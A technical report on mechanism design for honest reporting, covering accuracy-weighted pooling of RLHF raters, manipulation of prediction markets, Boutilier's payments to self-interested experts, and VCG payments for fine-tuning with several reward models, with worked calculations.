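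The bound protects much less against rare lies, because it limits only the total loss. If only 5 rounds in 1,000 matter and the pool gets all 5 completely wrong, its average loss rises by at most 0.005. A system that knows which rounds are important could count their losses more heavily. But then the ordinary rounds would hardly affect the weights, and the system would have to learn whom to trust from a few important cases, each of which it can score only after the decision.

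The bound also guarantees little unless at least one participant's reports are good. Suppose five participants with equal weight all believe 0.5, all want the decision to be 1, and all have c = 1. Each exaggerates by s(θ − b)/(s + c), or 0.083, and the decision is 0.583 in every round. If c is 0.1, the decision is 0.833. Regret is exactly zero in both cases, because everyone makes the same report and the pool does as well as any of them (own calculation). Someone who measured only regret would therefore not detect the exaggeration.

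The guarantee is meaningless where no reference signal exists. The algorithm will still run if the designer substitutes something else to score against, such as the majority's answer. Suppose ten raters judge whether a model should answer a certain kind of question. Seven sincerely say yes and three sincerely say no, and the system counts each departure from the majority as a loss of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the dissenters' combined share falls from 30% to 13% after ten such questions and to 5% after twenty (own calculation). The dissenters can keep their share only by lying, even though none of the ten raters has lied or made a mistake.

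Hao and Duan's mechanism for online RLHF has a reference signal, but it faces the same problem from raters with a stake in the model's behaviour.

### Traders who want to move the price

Prediction markets offer a practical test, because they reward accuracy with money and some of their traders want a particular price. A share pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, so people read a price of 0.60 as a probability of 60%. A trader who pushes the price away from what he believes must expect to lose money, but he may think the result is worth the loss. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that politicians used to bet on themselves to make their chances look better.

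In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran a laboratory market in which subjects traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that depended on the median price. These traders bid higher, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market price was as accurate as in the sessions without bonuses.

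This fitted the general view at the time that other traders quickly undo manipulation. An earlier field experiment by Colin Camerer also supported this view. He placed bets on random horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. But researchers can run only a few markets in the laboratory, usually with students trading on abstract questions. In studies of real manipulation attempts, nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation.

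Rasooly and Rozzi avoided both problems by manipulating 817 real markets themselves. They used Manifold, a site where users bet with play money they could convert into charitable donations. Its prices are about as accurate as those of more traditional prediction markets. For each market, they chose at random whether to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points, or do nothing. The first two groups of markets therefore started about 10 points apart. If other traders had fully corrected for the bets, that gap would have closed.

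The manipulation's effect was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone a quarter of it in the first week and less than half after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi designed the study to look at the first week and expected the effect to fade much more.

Their model suggests why the price does not fully return to its earlier level. Traders who think the price is now too high will bet against it, but they are risk-averse and have limited money, so they stop before pushing it all the way back. Some also take the new price as information and change their minds. In a simulation with eleven traders who never learn from the price, the price returns only about 40% of the way. If every trader adopts the market price as his own belief, it doesn't return at all.

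Prices recovered more from manipulation in busier markets. After a week, they had reverted by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the others. They had reverted by 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site where traders could look up an independent estimate, and by 23% for the rest. Some of these differences are only weakly significant, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. The effect of the manipulation was still clearly visible among the quarter of markets with the most traders.

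Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, so their experiment covered only markets that were cheap to move. A follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency convertible to dollars cost an average of $15.72 per trade. It moved prices by 4 points and found the same partial reversion over six days, with some signs that prices reverted faster. It is unclear whether large markets would resist manipulation better. Moving their prices costs far more, but so does moving them back, and a very expensive bet may persuade other traders that the buyer knows something.

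A shift of this size hardly affects average accuracy. If the original price was right and the manipulation leaves it 2.8 points off (half of the 60-day gap), the expected quadratic loss rises by less than 0.001 (own calculation). As with the regret bound, average accuracy can be good even when a decision is distorted. The shift would matter a good deal to a company that cancels a project whenever the market price implies less than a 50% chance of finishing on time.

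A trader with enough money may be able to distort a market's price. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with one rich, biased trader, who could shift the price roughly in proportion to his share of the market's capital. The shift was temporary, but it lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to revise their beliefs. Academic markets and PredictIt used to limit each trader to a few thousand dollars at most, while Kalshi, a newer exchange, announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

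Smart and colleagues cite a French national who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on the exchange Polymarket in 2024, temporarily raising Trump's odds. The bet is a doubtful case of manipulation, because someone who simply expected Trump to win would have made the same one.

### Can manipulators make a market more accurate?

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader, the manipulator, wants the price to be near a target. His loss grows with the square of the price's distance from that target, so his stake has the same form as the one in the exaggeration formula. If the other traders know his average target but not his exact one, they allow for the average and it has no effect on the price. The part they can't predict adds noise, and anyone who knows the true value can make money by trading against it. Traders therefore gain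 more from being well informed and put more effort into finding out the truth. As a result, the price can be more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

The argument holds only if some traders can find out the truth at a reasonable cost and have the money to act on it. Most of Rasooly and Rozzi's markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and correcting a 5-point error in one of them would have earned very little. The busier markets corrected more of the error, which is at least consistent with Hanson and Oprea's mechanism. But Hanson and Oprea's result concerns average accuracy, and a manipulator may only need to move one price on one day.

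Manipulation attracts opponents to a market but gives nobody a reason to join an accuracy-weighted pool. A trader who notices that a price is too high can profit by selling, and his profit grows with the size of the error. A forecaster who notices that a pooled probability is too high gains nothing by correcting it. His quadratic loss depends only on his own report and the outcome, so he still does best by reporting his belief, however badly someone else has distorted the pool.

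The possibility of manipulation does harm even where manipulation fails. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied experimentally how managers use market prices that someone may have manipulated. Managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating prices.

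## A weighting mechanism for online RLHF under both motives

Hao and Duan (2024) describe raters who want to pull the pooled label towards their own preferences, but the paper's truthfulness theorem is about raters who want a high weight. The mechanism uses no payments, because Hao and Duan expect billing to be complicated in practice. They specify it fully, including the learning rate, so one can model a rater with a stake in the outcome and calculate what he loses by lying.

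### From reports to weights

The loop of rating, pooling, training and reweighting runs over T time slots, perhaps a week each. In each slot, all N raters report a probability for every pair of responses in a batch (50 pairs in the simulations). Each rater starts with a raw weight of 1, so the first pooled labels are plain averages.

A pooled label is a probability, whereas standard DPO learns from pairs with a clear winner. Hao and Duan do not explain how they convert one to the other. The algorithm in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) draws the winner at random, using the pooled probability. Under that method, a rater who moves every pooled label in a batch of 50 pairs from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the winner in about five of them (own calculation).

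After customers have used the model, the system updates each rater's weight:

w′ = w(1 − α · mean squared error)

The error on a prompt is r − p, where r is the report and p is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The mean is over the batch, and α (alpha) is the step size, like η in the earlier formulas. The rule is the multiplicative update with quadratic loss, so the result of Roughgarden and Schrijvers implies that honesty maximises a rater's expected raw weight. Each later weight is a multiple of w′, so a lie today also lowers his expected weight in every later slot.

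### What the regret bound promises

Hao and Duan define regret as

R(T) = Σₜ mean[(pooled label − p)²] − minᵢ Σₜ mean[(bᵢ − p)²]

where bᵢ is rater i's true belief and each mean is over the batch in slot t. Unlike the usual definition, this one compares the pool with the raters' beliefs instead of their reports, so any bound on it depends on their being honest. The proof accordingly begins by substituting beliefs for reports.

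It then follows the standard argument about the total raw weight and arrives at

R(T) ≤ (ln N)/α + 9αT/8.

The step size α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes 3√(T ln N / 2). This is about 6% looser than the standard 2√(T ln N) because the proof adds a small, unnecessary term in each slot. Regret per slot therefore goes to zero as T grows.

The regret bound per slot goes to zero slowly. With five raters and 100 slots, the total bound is 26.9, which is weaker than the guarantee from always publishing 0.5, since that loses exactly 25 and so has regret of at most 25. With 10,000 slots the bound is 269, or 0.027 per slot, which is a useful guarantee, but at one slot a week 10,000 slots take 192 years (own calculations). Larger batches do not improve the bound, since it depends only on the number of slots.

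Plain averaging has no such guarantee. Hao and Duan prove this with a case in which one rater is always right and the others are mostly wrong. Averaging never gives the accurate rater more than 1/N of the weight, so the pool loses about the same amount in every slot and regret grows in proportion to T. This is a worst case, and an average can beat the best rater if the raters are similarly good and their mistakes are independent.

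For the simulations, Hao and Duan took posts from Reddit and had a model write pairs of summaries, which they used for DPO training. The preferences were synthetic, with a program drawing each rater's preference (between 0 and 1) and the customers' choices at random. With five raters over 100 slots, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, regret per slot fell towards zero under the mechanism but stayed level under averaging and a median rule. The simulations confirm that the update finds accurate raters, which the theorem already implied, but they provide no evidence about how people would respond to it.

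### Where the motive changes

In the paper, a rater wants to move the aggregate towards his own preference and "thus" wants a large weight in every slot. The paper gives no other argument for this step from influence to weight. It then defines his utility as the sum of his raw weights over all T slots, so neither the pooled label nor the model appears in it.

The utility also leaves out the pooling formula's division by the raters' total weight, so the theorem does not cover raters who want a large share of that total. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) makes the same point about the multiplicative update in general.

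Hao and Duan also treat a rater's preference and his forecast of the customers' choices as one number, although for many people these differ. Suppose a rater would put his own preference for the shorter response at 0.9 but thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that customers will prefer it. If he wants the mechanism to give him more weight, he should report 0.3. The data then reflect his estimate of the customers' taste and not his own taste. A company may want exactly that from its raters, but it is odd to call the result an aggregation of diverse preferences. A rater who cares about short answers also has an obvious reason to report more than 0.3.

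### Putting a rater with a stake into the mechanism

The numbers in this section were calculated for this report. This example keeps the mechanism but replaces the utility with closeness to an ideal point. There are five raters and 100 slots, so α is about 0.12. One rater believes that customers are equally likely to choose either response, but he wants the label to be 1. The other four report 0.5 throughout.

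If he reports 1 on every prompt in the first slot, the pooled labels move from 0.5 to 0.6. His expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so his expected raw weight is multiplied by 0.940 instead of 0.970, leaving it about 3% lower than if he had reported honestly. If he keeps reporting 1 on every prompt, his weight falls to half that of an honest rater after about 22 slots.

A longer run calls for a smaller step size, which makes each lie cheaper:

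| | 100 slots | 10,000 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Step size α | 0.120 | 0.012 |
| Weight lost per slot, lying on every prompt | 3.1% | 0.30% |
| Slots until his weight is half an honest rater's | about 22 | about 230 |
| Weight lost per slot, lying on one prompt in 50 | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| Average label if he always reports 1 | 0.534 | 0.504 |

In the last row, the mechanism eventually takes nearly all the weight from a rater who lies about everything, and over a long run he hardly affects the average. But the total damage he does is greater over a longer run. The amounts by which he shifts the label add up to about 3.4 over 100 slots and 37 over 10,000.

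This rater gains nothing from honesty. If he always reports 0.5, the label is 0.5 in every slot, however much weight he has. Weight is useful to him only because it lets him move later labels further, and he has to misreport to move them. He also has no reason to misreport as crudely as the rater in the table. If he has to make the same report in all 100 slots, a report of about 0.85 moves the average label furthest, by 0.039 instead of 0.034.

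Selective lying is the bigger problem. Suppose he cares about one topic, say how the model discusses a political dispute, and it comes up in one prompt out of 50. He reports 1 on that prompt and is honest about the other 49. Because the update averages his errors over the batch, the lie reduces his weight by about 0.06%. If he does this in all 100 slots, his share falls only from 20% to 19%. In the last slot he still moves the label on his topic from 0.5 to 0.595, almost as far as in the first.

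A designer could keep a separate weight for each topic, so that a rater who lies about the dispute loses influence on that topic at the full rate of 3% a slot. But the system would then have to estimate each rater's reliability on each topic from far fewer prompts, and someone would have to define the topics in advance.

### The 2026 version: answers the platform can check

Hao and Duan's 2026 paper applies the same update to phone users who report on their surroundings. These workers now want "influence or payment", and the model uses expected cumulative weight to represent both. The model fits workers well if a platform pays them in proportion to their weight.

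A footnote in the paper further limits the proof of truthfulness to workers whose utility is an increasing function of expected cumulative weight. The proof does not cover utilities that depend on how the weight changes over time. For example, suppose the platform drops anyone whose squared error on a question is above 0.3, and a worker who mainly wants to keep his job believes an event has a 60% chance of happening. If he honestly reports 0.6, his squared error is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so by his own estimate he has a 40% chance of being dropped. If he reports 0.5, his squared error is 0.25 either way and he keeps his job (own calculation).

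The other main change is that every question now has a correct answer. Besides road congestion, Hao and Duan consider whether a radio channel is free at a given moment. The platform can check this later by decoding receivers' acknowledgement packets or looking up a database of transmissions. Hao and Duan say that generic crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, can't be checked this way. Rating chatbot answers for tone or judgement seems much closer to those tasks than to reporting traffic.

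Checks can also be wrong. Suppose the recorded answer is the opposite of the true one with probability ε, independently of what anyone reports. A weight-seeking worker then predicts the record instead of the truth, and his best report is

(1 − 2ε)b + ε

which is never more than ε away from his belief. With ε = 0.1 and a belief of 0.9, he reports 0.82. A platform that knew ε could reverse the formula and recover the 0.9 (own calculation). The bound on regret per slot grows by 2ε, or 0.2 in this example, which is most of the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would lose.

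Hao and Duan also prove that an accurate newcomer eventually overtakes an established worker. This takes at most ln(k)/(αΔ) slots, rounded up, where k is the ratio of the established worker's weight to the newcomer's and Δ (delta) is the gap between their average losses. They call this quick adaptation because the bound grows only with the logarithm of k. But with five workers, the step size for 100 slots, a weight ratio of ten and a loss gap of 0.1, the bound is 193 slots, which is longer than the whole run (own calculation). Slow adjustment also helps anyone who builds up weight honestly and then starts to misuse it.

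### Why the rival updates fail

The 2026 paper compares the mechanism with other ways of setting weights. One is expectation-maximisation (EM), which estimates the true answers and the workers' reliability together from the reports alone, and so rewards agreement with the majority. If five workers each start with an assumed reliability of 70%, and four say yes while the fifth says no, EM puts the probability that the true answer is no at about 7% (own calculation). EM will credit the fifth worker with more reliability if he says yes, whatever he saw.

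Hedge does use the outside check, but it fails because the exponential in its update means the quadratic loss no longer gives a proper rule. A worker who wants a high expected weight then gains by slightly exaggerating the probability of whichever outcome he thinks more likely. Hedge is truthful for a worker who wants a high expected logarithm of his weight, because the logarithm undoes the exponential, but Hao and Duan's update is not truthful for that worker. So even among people who only want weight, the right update depends on how they value it.

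The exaggeration is small at ordinary learning rates. For five workers and 20 slots, the step size formula gives a learning rate of about 0.27. If Hedge uses the same rate, a worker who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.72, and the exaggeration is at most roughly 0.03 for any belief (own calculations).

### One worker at a time

Asking everybody is expensive, so Hao and Duan also design a version in which the platform asks one worker per slot, chosen with probability equal to his share. His report becomes the label. When the platform picks a worker it lowers his score γ (gamma), which starts at 1, by an amount that grows with his error and is larger for workers it rarely picks. His new weight is then

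w′ = (1 − β)γ + β

where β (beta) is a small constant that keeps every worker in play. The weights of the others stay the same.

Under this version, a worker who only wants the label to match his honest belief no longer has a reason to overshoot, but a worker who believes 0.5 and wants 1 still reports 1. His expected effect on the label is the same as under pooling, because a one-in-five chance of setting it to 1 moves it as far on average as a fifth of the weight. With five workers and 100 slots, β is about 0.21, so the platform will still pick him at least 4% of the time, however often he lies (own calculations).

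Hao and Duan claim that regret in this version also grows only with √T. The truthful algorithm that Freeman and colleagues built for the same restriction, with experts who care about their share, has a weaker guarantee of order T^(2/3). But the proof of the √T claim contains a mistake. One step replaces 1/N with the supposedly larger 2β/N, on the grounds that β is at most 1/2. That replacement is valid only if β is at least 1/2, and the β in the theorem shrinks towards zero as T grows.

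The mistake matters because the mechanism can fail in this way. Scores can only fall, so if even the best worker makes some errors, his score eventually becomes tiny, everyone's weight settles near β, and the platform goes back to choosing almost at random. Suppose there are five honest workers over 100,000 slots, the best with an average loss of 0.15 and the others with 0.25. The best worker's chance of selection rises from 20% to about half by slot 30,000, then falls back to about 20% by the end. As T increases, near-random selection takes up a growing share of the run, so regret per slot tends to 0.08 instead of zero (own calculations).

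The simulations would not have revealed this problem, because their best worker is always within 0.1 of the correct answer. His score therefore hardly changes over the 2,500 slots, and his chance of selection rises to nearly 80%. Normalising the scores before adding β would probably fix it, but then the worker's weight would depend on everyone else's scores, and the truthfulness proof would need redoing.

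### Tests on GPT-2

The 2024 simulations measured regret, whereas the 2026 paper also tests the trained model. Hao and Duan use recordings of about 500,000 WiFi transmissions over four radio channels. The "workers" are radio users who each use their own measurements, which vary in noise and bias, to estimate the probability that a channel is busy. The platform combines their reports into labels and uses these to train GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, to answer "busy" or "idle". Each of the 20 rounds has 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions.

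The mechanism performed best in every comparison, with 5, 15 or 25 workers and with four sizes of GPT-2, whether the platform received reports from all the workers or only one per round. The median rule was second best. Models trained on labels from EM and Hedge did worse than the original GPT-2, which Hao and Duan attribute to untruthful reports.

That is plausible for EM, but for Hedge it is hard to reconcile with an incentive to exaggerate by at most 0.03, unless the experiment used a much higher learning rate or had its simulated workers lie by more than was in their interest. The measure of success is also generous, because it counts the test questions that the trained model gets right and the original gets wrong but does not subtract those where training replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

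The experiment shows that accuracy weighting can produce useful training labels when some sources are much better than others and the answers can be checked. But its workers are radios with assigned motives, and they have no actual stake in whether GPT-2 outputs "busy".

### Is weight a fair stand-in for influence?

Hao and Duan's way of modelling raters is defensible. A rater's effect on a label is his share of the total weight times the distance between his report and the others' average, so without weight he has no effect. A rater who expects to care about many future labels, but doesn't yet know which, has good reason to protect his weight in the meantime. If his honest belief already differs from the others' in the direction he favours, a larger weight also helps him even if he reports honestly.

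The case is stronger when the platform can check the answers. Most people who report on a radio channel have no stake in the answer and presumably want to be paid. But a driver could report congestion on his usual route to keep others off it, and a radio user could claim that a channel is busy to have it to himself. The platform would find out at the next update and cut his weight by about 3% if he lied about everything, or by far less if he lied only about his own street.

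*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the main objection, which is that people care about what the final model does, not about an intermediate estimate of preferences. If anything, this understates the gap between raters' assumed motives and the outcome, because raters in Hao and Duan's setup care about their weight and not even about the estimate. The weight affects the pooled label, which in turn affects the model. A rater who cares about the model's behavior can find it worthwhile to give up weight to move a label, or to let most labels go against him if the few he cares about decide how the model behaves on his topic.

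## Paying participants for the effect of their reports

A participant with a stake in the decision misreports because he gains from changing it. If the system knows how much he gains, it can deduct that amount from his pay, so that only his score matters to him. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops this approach for a single expert.

### One forecaster with a known stake

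In Boutilier's example, a mayor has to hold a ceremony in either the town park or a private banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain and moves indoors if it reaches a threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits a little when she hires it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the mayor pays the forecaster 1 minus his quadratic loss, and a booking is worth 0.01 to the forecaster (all numbers in this example are this report's own calculations). If he believes 0.45 and reports it, the ceremony goes to the park. If he reports 0.5 instead, his expected score falls by 0.05², or 0.0025, but he gains 0.01 from the booking. He gains by misreporting whenever his belief b is below 0.5 and (0.5 − b)² is less than 0.01, which means for any b between 0.4 and 0.5. Below 0.4 he reports honestly, because reporting 0.5 would lower his expected score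 by more than the booking is worth.

The mayor can fix this by deducting 0.01 from his pay whenever she hires the hall. He then gains nothing overall from the booking, so he does best by reporting what he believes.

Boutilier's Theorem 5 covers any set of decisions and outcomes. A payment rule makes honesty optimal if and only if it has the form

payment = proper score − the expert's utility from the decision taken.

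So every payment rule that works must include the deduction. A plain score generally fails because the forecaster's benefit from the mayor's choice jumps by 0.01 at the mayor's threshold. Under a proper score, an honest expert's expected reward is a convex function of his belief, so it cannot jump anywhere between 0 and 1. The score plus the forecaster's benefit is therefore not a proper score. Multiplying the score by 100 would shrink the range of beliefs for which he lies from 0.1 to 0.01, but just below the threshold, lying would still reduce his expected score by almost nothing. A plain score is enough only in special cases, such as when he would prefer to switch venues at exactly the mayor's threshold.

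The mayor does not have to announce her threshold if she promises to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision she makes. Keeping the threshold secret while paying a plain score is less effective, because he can still guess where it is. Boutilier also suggests that she could decide at random, with the chance of going indoors rising smoothly with the forecast. That removes the jump, but according to the exaggeration formula the forecaster would still distort his report a little.

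Everybody can see whether it rained, wherever the ceremony took place. Decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several possible decisions, lack this advantage because people observe only the chosen option's outcome.

The forecaster must also be willing to take part. Boutilier gives two conditions:

- Under weak participation, an honest expert's expected payment is never negative.
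- Under strong participation, his payment and his benefit from the decision together are never worth less than his favourite decision would be without any payment. He then has no reason to stay away and hope for the best.

Both conditions hold easily here, since the forecaster expects a score of at least 0.75. If the mayor instead charged him his quadratic loss, she would need to pay him a fixed fee of 0.26 to meet either condition. A fixed fee does not affect what he reports.

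The cheapest rule that meets the strong condition pays the forecaster 0.01 when the mayor chooses the park and nothing when she chooses the hall. He ends up with 0.01 either way, so he has no reason to lie, but also none to work on his forecast. The same rule costs nothing if the expert always wants what the decision-maker wants. Boutilier therefore recommends consulting experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests align well with the decision-maker's, or employees whose manager can require a forecast.

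### When the stake is only roughly known

The mayor probably doesn't know exactly what a booking is worth to the forecaster. Boutilier supposes that she knows each of his utilities to within a range of width δ and deducts a value that lies in that range. The forecaster can then gain at most 2δ by lying. He gains the most when she underestimates his benefit from the decision he lies to get and overestimates his benefit from the decision she would have made if he had been honest. If she picks the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, he can gain at most δ.

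Boutilier also shows that the size of the lie is at most √(4δ/m), where m measures how sharply the expected score curves. The limit falls to √(2δ/m) if she picks the same point in every range. For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, these limits are √(2δ) and √δ.

Suppose the mayor deducts 0.01 but the booking is really worth 0.012. The forecaster keeps a stake of 0.002 and still lies for beliefs in a band from about 0.455 to 0.5. If the booking is worth only 0.008, the mayor has deducted too much, and the forecaster lies to keep the ceremony outdoors for beliefs between 0.5 and about 0.545. The width of the band is proportional to the square root of the stake, so removing 80% of the stake narrows the band by only about 55%.

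These lies do limited harm because they happen when the mayor is nearly indifferent between the two venues. Suppose a rained-out ceremony costs the town 1 and the hall costs 0.5. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.455 and sends the mayor indoors costs the town an expected 0.045. If all beliefs are equally likely, the average loss per ceremony is 0.001, compared with 0.005 if she makes no deduction at all (own calculations).

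She can narrow the band further by making the score stricter near the threshold, as Boutilier proposes. For example, she could require the forecaster to bet 0.05 at even odds on rain whenever his report sends her indoors. If he puts the chance of rain just below 0.5, the bet is slightly unfavourable to him, and with a remaining stake of 0.002 the band shrinks from 0.045 to about 0.017 (own calculation). The drawback is that the bet favours him whenever rain is likely.

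Boutilier also states a tighter limit on the lie, 2δ/m, for scores that penalise every lie at least in proportion to its size. No such score exists if reports can take any value between 0 and 1, because the slope of the honest expert's expected reward would have to rise by at least 2m between any two beliefs, however close, and so would increase without bound. But a score can have this property at a few chosen points, and for a yes-or-no event Boutilier's local version of the result requires it only at the thresholds.

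Two problems remain. With several interested experts, the cost of keeping them honest grows in proportion to their number, even if they all want the same thing. The mayor also can't just ask the forecaster how much a booking is worth to him, because he would say "nothing" to avoid the deduction. Preliminary work by Boutilier and Tuomas Sandholm suggests that no payment rule can in general get experts to report both their forecast and their stake truthfully while the decision-maker chooses whatever is best for herself.

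### Charging people for what they cost the others

People will reveal their stakes under a different arrangement, in which the system chooses the decision with the highest total value to the participants. The payments that make this work take their name from William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, and economists usually call them VCG payments. Each participant states what every option is worth to him in money. The system picks the option with the highest total and charges him

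(the best total the others could have had without him) − (the total the others actually get).

Suppose one person values option A at 5, two people value option B at 3 each, and everyone values the other option at 0. B wins by 6 to 5. If either B supporter were absent, A would win by 5 to 3. Each B supporter's presence therefore reduces the total value the other two people receive from 5 to 3, so each B supporter pays 2. The A supporter pays nothing because his presence doesn't change the outcome.

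A participant's report affects what he pays only by changing the decision. If the A supporter claimed that A is worth 7 to him, A would win by 7 to 6, but he would pay 6, the amount the others lost, for something worth 5 to him. A B supporter who claims 10 still pays 2. If he claims only 1 to look less interested, A wins and he loses a net benefit of 1.

This works in general because each participant's value minus his charge equals a total minus an amount he can't influence. The total is his true value plus the values the others report. If he reports honestly, the system chooses the decision that maximises that total. The argument assumes that his utility is quasilinear, which means it equals his value for the decision minus the money he pays. *Inference Auctions* (2026), which uses VCG payments to schedule users' requests to a language model, states the guarantee only for users with quasilinear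 utility.

VCG payments also remove the incentive to exaggerate when reports are averaged. Suppose each of N raters loses the square of the distance between the average and his ideal point, measured in money. The plain average of the ideal points minimises the raters' combined loss, and a rater who reports r when the others average m pays (N − 1)(r − m)²/N². The rater who wants a score of 7 when four others report 6 now pays 0.16 if he reports 7 honestly and 2.56 if he reports 10. Including the payment, he loses 0.80 in the first case and 2.60 in the second (own calculations).

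*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* applies the same idea to raters who report probabilities. Its example of manipulation uses a pooling rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. One rater gives the first answer 0.6 and everybody else gives it 0.2, so honest reports produce 1/3. The first rater can raise the result to exactly 0.6 by reporting 13/15, however many people disagree with him. The paper proposes choosing the pooled probability with the smallest total distance from all the reports, and charging each rater for how much further his report moves the result from the others' reports. For suitable measures of distance, this produces a familiar pooling rule, so the payments don't require a new one.

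Raters usually compare responses rather than state what each response is worth. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate these values from comparisons. A planner asks each person a fixed set of questions, fits a model of that person's costs to the answers, and uses the fitted costs to compute the decision and the payments. The upper bound on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of questions per person.

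Landolt and colleagues simulated households that shift their electricity use for money. After 1,000 questions, a household that exaggerated its costs gained up to 0.22 if the planner paid households their inferred costs, but at most 0.03 under VCG. The researchers suggest testing the method on real preference data.

The method also has to assume that the planner knows how noisy each person's choices are. In its model, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time values A 1 unit more than B, and someone who picks A 95% of the time values it about 2.9 units more (own calculation). But the second person may just be choosing more carefully. Without a separate measure of carelessness, the planner would treat him as caring almost three times as much.

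### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

RLHF researchers usually take for granted that raters do not misrepresent their preferences, as *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes to the other extreme and treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a case in which strategic reporting is easy to imagine. A company fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, and they share the cost. Each group submits a reward model, which gives every possible response a number, and states how many members it has. The company trains the model to maximise

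the sum of (group size × the group's expected reward) − a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

Each group has to scale its reward model so that the highest value, or the sum of all values, is 1. This prevents a group from gaining influence by multiplying all its values by a thousand, but it can still exaggerate the differences between them.

Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting its preferences. If a group gives every response some positive value but likes some more than others, it can always do better by understating the value of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report, so honesty is a strictly dominated strategy. The proof assumes that the trained model never completely rules out any response. If the least favourite response already has a value of 0, the group needs a subtler lie. Sun and colleagues give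 a condition under which one exists, and argue that the condition nearly always holds. A group that likes all responses equally has no reason to lie.

Take two groups of one member each and two responses, which the initial model gives equally often. The first group values them at 1 and 0.4, and the second group at 0.4 and 1. The penalty is the standard one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a weight of 1. If the first group understates its 0.4 as 0, this is what happens to it (own calculation):

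| | Honest report | Understated report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of its preferred response | 50% | 60% |
| Value of the model to the group | 0.700 | 0.759 |
| Payment | 0.044 | 0.123 |
| Value minus payment | 0.656 | 0.636 |

Without the payment, the lie gains the group 0.059. With it, the lie costs the group about 0.020.

Sun and colleagues use what they call the affine maximiser payment. Ordinary VCG payments don't quite fit because the training objective includes a penalty that is nobody's personal value. Sun and colleagues count this penalty together with the other groups' values when they calculate the loss caused by a group's participation. Under this payment, each group does best by honestly reporting both its reward model and its number of members, and an honest group never ends up with negative utility.

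A company that dislikes these charges has few alternatives. For training objectives of this kind in which small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from the affine maximiser payment only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The company can therefore give every group a discount, but it can't change how the charge varies with what a group reports. The affine maximiser payment is also the lowest possible if no group is ever to receive money. It doesn't apply to goals that aren't a sum of separate values, such as maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off group.

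Estimation errors matter about as much as they do for Boutilier's mayor. If the company's version of each reward model is off by at most ε for any response, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama-2 7B, a fairly small and now old language model. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted humorous ones. In the other task, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the text. The first group either overstated its size or exaggerated how much its preferences differed from the second group's. Both lies gave it a model it liked better, but in every setting the payment exceeded the gain.

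The groups were reward models with invented sizes, so the experiments don't show whether real customers would lie or understand the payment. To save computing time, Sun and colleagues trained a separate model for each preference, blended these into a small set of candidates, and chose the best candidate for each set of reports. The theorem already guarantees that honesty is optimal when the system picks the best of a fixed set, so the more informative result is that crude lies were enough to change which model was chosen.

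Calculating the charges takes a lot of computation. For each group, the company has to train the model again without that group to find out what the others would have had, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the company paying some of the groups. Similar problems arise in electricity markets. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) uses VCG payments only as a benchmark because they can run a deficit and require an extra optimisation for every participant.

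### Paying for effort is different

Many proposals to pay raters for good feedback are meant to discourage careless answers rather than attempts to influence the outcome. A rater who clicks at random saves time, and a developer who can't check his answers may not notice. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) designs payments under which a rater earns less by answering without looking than by working honestly, even though nobody knows the right answers. The payments depend on how a rater's answers correlate with those of his peers.

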